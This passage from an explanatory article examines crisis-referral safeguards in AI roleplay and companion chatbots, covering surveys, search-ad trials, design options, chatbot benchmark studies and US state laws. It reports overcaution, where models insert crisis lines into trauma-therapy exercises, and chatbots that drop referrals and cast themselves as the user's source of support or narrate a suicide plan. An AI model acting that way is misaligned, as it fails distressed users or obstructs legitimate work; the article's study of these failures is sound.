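In the survey, chatbots' suggestions of professional or crisis support had no detectable link with whether people then contacted a professional. The odds ratio was 1.09, where 1 means no association, but the plausible range ran from 0.66 to 1.86, so a modest benefit or a modest harm is possible. People whose chatbots suggested talking to a friend, relative or peer had about twice the odds of contacting a trusted person. Neither result establishes cause. Chatbots may suggest crisis support more often to people who are already less able to seek it, and people with good friends may get more suggestions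 to call them.

### Evidence from search adverts

Advertising systems count clicks and calls as they happen, so their data don't depend on memory as surveys do. *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* (Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues, 2023) reports on two campaigns that showed an advert to people whose searches suggested distress or suicidal thoughts. The first ran in the United States for 16 days in 2019 and led to a page with the national crisis line's number. Google displayed the advert 16,505 times. People clicked it 664 times, and 101 calls followed, or about six for every thousand displays.

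The second campaign, in Australia in 2022, was the randomised trial. Its advert led to a website with personal stories, calming activities and links to support services. People clicked on 5.2% of the 120,881 displays, and 23% of those clicks led to what the researchers counted as engagement. This included not only opening the list of services but also downloading any file or staying on the site for more than two minutes.

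In the Australian trial, people who searched in openly suicidal terms clicked less often than people whose searches showed only distress (3.5% versus 5.1%). *Using Google Search Ads to Promote Lethal Means Safety in Military Veterans* (2026) likewise reports its weakest engagement from searches about suicidal thoughts. But in the Australian trial, people who searched in suicidal terms were more likely to use the site once they clicked, so about 1.1% of displays led to engagement in both groups.

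The trial randomised less than its title suggests, only whether people who had already clicked saw a general website or one tailored to their age. It had no comparison group without the advert, so some of the callers might have found the number anyway. The researchers compared their results with typical figures for commercial advertising, which gives little evidence about preventing suicide. They did not measure what happened on the calls or whether anyone was safer afterwards. Counts of displays and clicks also don't separate people in danger from worried parents or students writing essays.

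Searching also differs from roleplay because a person using Google is already looking for something, and the advert is one of several answers. Someone in the middle of a roleplay is busy with a story and may only want to close the crisis pop-up.

Even people who visit a helpline's website often don't contact the helpline. About 3,800 people a month complete an anonymous self-test for suicidal thoughts on the Dutch helpline's website. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) reports that 70% of them score high, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline.

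The protocol for the Dutch trial describes an earlier attempt to narrow that gap inside Koko, a mental health app. Jaroszewski and colleagues added a brief automated step meant to overcome people's reluctance to use the crisis services that the app recommended. Use of crisis services rose by 23%, according to the review *Improving Suicide Prevention in Primary Care for Differing Levels of Behavioral Health* (2022). The step is closer to a pop-up than a search advert is, and the result suggests that the words around a referral matter. But Koko's users came for mental health support rather than a story, and so few used crisis services to begin with that the number remained small even after the increase.

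### The missing experiment

None of these studies randomly showed a crisis pop-up to some people during roleplay and not to others. Such an experiment would have to record whether people contacted anyone, how they were doing some days later, and what the character wrote after the pop-up. It would be hard to justify withholding the pop-up from someone who seemed to be in danger, but a company could show everyone a pop-up and compare two versions of it.

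Simulated chats can stand in for part of that experiment. Researchers can repeat them whenever a company changes its model, without putting anyone at risk, and check whether the character drops the story or carries on. But simulated chats cannot show what a frightened person does after seeing the message. Surveys can explain why someone might ignore a crisis line, but they can't separate the effect of the referral from the condition of the person who received it. The adverts led to real calls, but the callers had been searching online rather than roleplaying.

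The missing call rate matters a lot to the choice of trigger. In the invented example above, the loose setting caught 600 more crises than the strict one but interrupted 9,000 more stories. If people called after a pop-up as rarely as they did after the American advert, those 600 extra pop-ups would lead to about four calls. If one person in ten called, they would lead to 60. A pop-up might also help someone who never calls, by making them pause or text a friend, and call counts would not include that.

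## Other designs and what the law requires

Instead of showing a pop-up, an app could respond to a trigger by having the character change the plot, having the model drop the role and ask a question, or stopping the chat. It can also act before any trigger fires, by limiting which stories it allows or who can write them.

### What each design does to the story

Suppose the knight in the earlier example tells the innkeeper that he doesn't expect to see the spring. A pop-up that the user can dismiss interrupts a novelist for a few seconds and gives someone in danger a number to call, but it doesn't change the innkeeper's next line.

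The innkeeper could instead refuse to let the knight ride out alone, and send for his sister. This lets the story continue, and a user who is only writing fiction might not even notice the safeguard. A user who is expressing their own despair through the knight sees a character take it seriously, but a fictional sister can't help them, so this design still needs a referral to real help alongside it.

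Models can decline a scene without breaking character. For *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) built a roleplay site modelled on Character.AI. Its characters refused explicit sexual requests with a joke or a firm limit while staying in character, but they generally didn't do this with self-harm. In the paper's example, a participant asked a character from a television drama whether he would prefer death to prison, and the character chose death. The researchers worry that the system couldn't distinguish roleplay from a real decision. But the participant's question is also a fair one about the plot of the series, and a writer would expect an answer.

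The model can also step out of the story and ask whether the user is thinking about suicide. This breaks immersion, but the answer can provide information that the other designs can't. A novelist can say it's only a story and continue the roleplay. Someone in danger is asked directly, and clinical research that Judd and colleagues cite suggests that asking doesn't put the idea into people's heads. Some people will deny having suicidal thoughts, so one "no" shouldn't turn the safeguard off for the rest of the chat.

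Stopping the chat is the surest way to prevent a character from narrating someone's suicide plan, as one did in MIRROR-Eval a turn after a filter had interrupted it. It also cuts off a person who may have nobody else to talk to. Because a false alarm would end the whole scene for someone writing fiction, a company would probably require stronger signs of risk before stopping a chat and so miss more crises.

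Limits on themes, by contrast, govern the fiction rather than the user. *Suicide And Self-harm*, a policy from the roleplay site JanitorAI, allows characters in a serious story to have suicidal thoughts or a past attempt, but the story must not encourage or glamorise suicide, present it as inevitable or give practical details. These are sensible rules for writing, but a user in despair can obey all of them, so the site still needs a way to notice that user. JanitorAI has a separate crisis protocol for California's law.

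A company can combine these designs. An opinion piece in the science magazine Undark (2025) argues that when a user shows signs of risk, a chatbot should tone down the content, stop mirroring delusions and direct the user to human support.

### When the user says no

People often turn down referrals, which is a problem for every design that offers them. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,550 scripted chats with 17 general-purpose chatbots from eight companies. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, ranging from a passive wish to be dead to an intention to act. The user then declined every referral, up to ten times, and finally changed the subject to medieval history.

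Every chat contained a referral, nearly always in the first reply, but the chatbots differed widely after the first refusal. The researchers measured persistence, the number of refusals after which a chatbot was still recommending outside help. Mean persistence ranged from 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. In all five product lines where the researchers tested two versions, the newer one stopped recommending help after fewer refusals.

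A chatbot can score high without handling the refusal well. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating the referral, but once the subject had changed, it asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of replies. The four Claude models rarely mentioned outside help after a refusal but asked about safety in nearly every reply.

Of 8,818 chatbot replies that urged outside help, only 173 (2%) asked what was stopping the user from seeking it. Someone who fears a hospital admission needs a different answer from someone who doesn't know what number to call. Courses that teach lay people to help in a suicidal crisis emphasize finding out what the barrier is. But Nepal and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested which kind of follow-up gets more people to seek help.

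The scores themselves are weak evidence about roleplay, because the researchers gave the models no persona or hidden instructions and the user spoke plainly in the first person. Companion apps in MIRROR-Eval rarely gave a referral in the first place. But the same difficulty arises in roleplay, because a user who closes a pop-up has also declined a referral, and the character would have to ask why since the pop-up can't.

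Chatbots that stopped referring sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support, with a correlation of −0.80 across the 17 chatbots. This result is more worrying for companion apps because a companion character usually has that role from the start. The character seems likely to slip into it after a refusal at least as easily as these chatbots did, although the study did not test this.

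### Reminders and misplaced referrals

A referral shows the user where to find help. A reminder is a notice that the chatbot isn't human, which apps usually show on a timer, whatever the conversation is about. A person can know that a character is software and still need a crisis line, so a reminder doesn't replace a referral, though the two are easy to confuse because both come from outside the story.

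In a February 2026 opinion paper, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo object to compulsory reminders that a chatbot isn't human. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they argue that users already know they are talking to a chatbot and become attached anyway. Some people confide in a chatbot because it isn't a person who might judge them. The researchers say a reminder may deepen an isolated person's loneliness and, in the most extreme cases, could drive suicidal thoughts.

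This argument draws on related research, and neither researcher has tested reminders on people in crisis. Interviewed for *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real?* (Kokal, 2026), Laestadius described Replika users who felt suicidal after their chatbot behaved in ways that broke the illusion. Those users were reacting to erratic behaviour, which is much more upsetting than a small-print reminder, so their experience is more relevant to a character that suddenly drops its role. An expert panel of the American Psychological Association takes the opposite view and encourages developers to include reminders, and Undark's piece recommends making them frequent.

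Laestadius supports other guardrails and thinks a chatbot should never lie about what it is. The argument gives no reason to withhold a crisis line. If anything, it is a reason to show the number without also telling the user at that moment that their confidant is unreal.

The case against automatic referrals has to rest on other research, such as *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026). It tested four models on 250 scenarios from prolonged exposure, a trauma treatment in which the patient deliberately relives a painful memory with a therapist. The patient's distress is part of the treatment, and interrupting it can reinforce the avoidance the therapy is meant to undo. Three other AI models judged the replies, and the researchers counted 274 flagged cases in which a model put crisis lines or emergency services into an exercise where they didn't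 belong.

Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite accounted for 139 of these, Qwen 3.5 for 83, GPT-OSS-20B for 50 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for two. The judges agreed only moderately about crisis resources, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but the gap between 139 and two is too large to ignore. It suggests that a model can learn to recognise when distress is part of an exercise, though it doesn't show that the same model would notice a real crisis inside a story.

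A missed crisis can end in death, while an unneeded crisis line number usually only spoils a scene. This argument for showing the number is stronger for roleplay than for therapy, because a patient in prolonged exposure is watched by a clinician who knows their history, and a person alone with a character is not. It's therefore reasonable for a companion app to accept more false alarms than a clinic would. How many more depends partly on whether Laestadius and Campos-Castillo are right that some interruptions are themselves harmful.

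### Safeguards that adapt to the person

Deng and colleagues argue that no single setting suits everyone. They recruited 102 adults in Australia who had used roleplay companions before. Participants chatted with characters on the researchers' site for seven days, rated their mood several times a day, and then stayed off the site for another seven days. The researchers grouped them by their initial scores for depression, loneliness and social anxiety. Fifty-seven scored low on all three, and the other 45 fell into three groups that were more vulnerable.

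Mood tended to rise during a session. Depression scores fell over the week of use in two of the vulnerable groups. In one of these, the "mild distress" group, the researchers report that scores rose again in the week without the characters. They take this as a sign that short-term relief can hide a later decline. But that group had only ten people, and the published statistics are inconsistent. The paper reports a Z score of 1.05 with a p-value of 0.040, but that Z score would normally give a p-value of about 0.29, so the rebound may well be due to chance. The study also had no comparison group that went without the characters throughout.

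An automated filter, whose results the researchers checked, found 70 exchanges about self-harm among 17,305. The low-scoring group wrote 53% of all the exchanges and 51% of those about self-harm. Self-harm content was therefore almost no help in identifying distressed participants, and a trigger based only on content would have interrupted the two groups about equally often.

The researchers therefore want apps to consider each user and their patterns over time. An app might ask new users why they have come, show some of them fewer antagonistic or romantic characters, and look for recurring self-harm themes. It could also offer crisis resources when the user leaves. That would avoid interrupting the story, but someone in danger halfway through would get help late.

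Deng and colleagues excluded anyone who was experiencing a serious mental health condition or having psychiatric treatment. This was a sensible precaution, but it removed many of the people a crisis pop-up is meant for. The depression questionnaire, the PHQ-8, also has no question about suicidal thoughts. The study is a reason to try adaptive safeguards, but it provides no evidence yet that they would protect a suicidal user.

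They would also require the app to collect more information about its users. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out that even the existing duty to detect suicidal thoughts may lead companies to analyse and keep sensitive mental health information. An app that tracks someone's state of mind over weeks would hold far more of this information.

### Age as the dividing line

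Character.AI chose a much simpler distinction, age, when it ended open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025. The company cited news reports and regulators' questions about how such chat might affect teenagers even when content filters worked perfectly. Those concerns have little to do with how accurately a pop-up is triggered, because if attachment to the chatbot is itself the danger, a better pop-up won't remove it.

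Reddit posts from before the ban show what some teenagers could lose and gain from it. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2026) analysed 318 posts by Character.AI users who gave their age as 13 to 17. Many had started using the app for emotional support or creative play. Some described lost sleep, falling grades and strained relationships, and wanted to stop. Frustration with the app's restrictions was one reason teenagers left.

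The researchers found these posts by searching for words related to addiction and attachment, so the posts can't show how common these problems are. They also end in April 2025 and are about earlier restrictions. Still, they make it plausible that the ban relieved some teenagers and took a source of comfort from others. Some will have gone to other apps, as users annoyed by the filter had done before.

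The ban uses age alone to decide who is too vulnerable for the product, with the cutoff at 18. It does nothing for adults, who still have the open-ended chat and depend on the same trigger. In Deng and colleagues' sample, 44% of the adults fell into the vulnerable groups, even after the researchers had screened out people with serious conditions.

### What the statutes say

California and New York both require a referral to a crisis service. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), a companion chatbot may not engage with users unless its operator maintains a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include a notification that refers any user who "expresses suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm" to a crisis service. The operator must publish the protocol's details and measure suicidal ideation using "evidence-based methods", which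 the law doesn't define.

New York's shorter rule, *Prohibitions and requirements* (New York State Senate, 2025), requires an AI companion to have a protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal ideation or self-harm expressed by the user, and for referring the user to a crisis service when it detects either.

The two states differ more on reminders. New York requires operators to notify every user that they are not communicating with a human. According to Counsel Stack's *Notifications* (2026), the notice must appear at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours while the interaction continues. California requires reminders every three hours only for users the operator knows are minors, and these must also prompt the user to take a break. It requires a notice for adults only if a reasonable person would otherwise think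 the chatbot was human.

Neither law makes an exception for fiction. California exempts characters in video games, but only if they stick to the game and can't discuss mental health or self-harm. Any exemption in New York's law comes from its definition of an AI companion. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025) covers only systems that remember earlier sessions, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a dialogue about matters personal to the user. An app that only wrote stories might not meet all three conditions, but a companion app that also asks about the user's day probably would.

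Neither statute specifies whether a user who types the knight's despair has "expressed" suicidal ideation. A company could argue that only the knight has, but that would be risky. Californians injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, while the law sets no penalty for an unnecessary referral. A cautious company would therefore choose the looser trigger and accept more false alarms.

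California's duty to prevent "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content" also creates a problem for writers, because read literally it could cover a scene like Ophelia's death in *Hamlet*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* describes the duty more narrowly, as a ban on content that encourages or explains self-harm. That rule is more workable, but the statute isn't worded that way.

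### Laws passed in 2026

Oregon and Washington passed companion-chatbot laws that take effect on 1 January 2027, and their wording on content is closer to that narrower reading.

| | Content the operator must prevent | Reminders that the chatbot is not human |
|---|---|---|
| California | Suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm content | Every three hours for known minors |
| New York (2025 law) | No separate rule | At the start and every three hours for everyone |
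| Oregon | Content that encourages suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm | Every three hours for likely minors |
| Washington | Content that encourages self-harm or describes how to commit it | At the start and every three hours; hourly for minors |

Washington's protocol may use "automated or human-mediated responses" to refer people to help, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Either a pop-up or a staff member could therefore make the referral.

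The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) goes further than the others on what happens after a referral. If a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts, the operator must have an "additional intervention" ready, based on clinical best practice. This comes closest to the situation Nepal and colleagues tested. The law doesn't specify the intervention, which could be anything from a direct question to a call to emergency services. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that an unsuccessful Virginia bill would have required reasonable efforts to alert emergency services or the police in some high-risk cases, which raised serious privacy concerns.

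The first version of Oregon's bill, published by the Oregon Legislative Assembly, would have required the app to interrupt a conversation immediately if the user expressed suicidal thoughts. It would also have required a notice before every reply that the output was artificial, which would have made roleplay almost unreadable. The final text includes neither provision.

MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists eleven states with companion-chatbot laws by June 2026, including California and New York, which passed theirs in 2025, though it gives the total as twelve. All of these laws require some form of crisis referral and reminder.

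California and New York have since added rules for children. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that California's governor signed a law in September requiring chatbot developers to assess the risks to children, show what they have done about them and submit to an independent audit. An auditor could ask for the error rates that companies have so far not disclosed. California's new laws also limit chatbot sessions, according to Lecher (2026) in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.

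New York's governor signed another act on 28 October, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, it requires age checks and bans 12 categories of unsafe feature in companion chatbots for under-18s, including encouraging self-harm and pretending to be human. The act may apply directly to fiction, since Digital Watch's *New York passes child protection law targeting AI companion chatbots* describes a ban on systems presenting themselves as "real or fictional human beings" in ways that could mislead minors. That wording would prohibit a character who insists to a 15-year-old that he is real, though it may allow a knight who never claims to be anything but a character.
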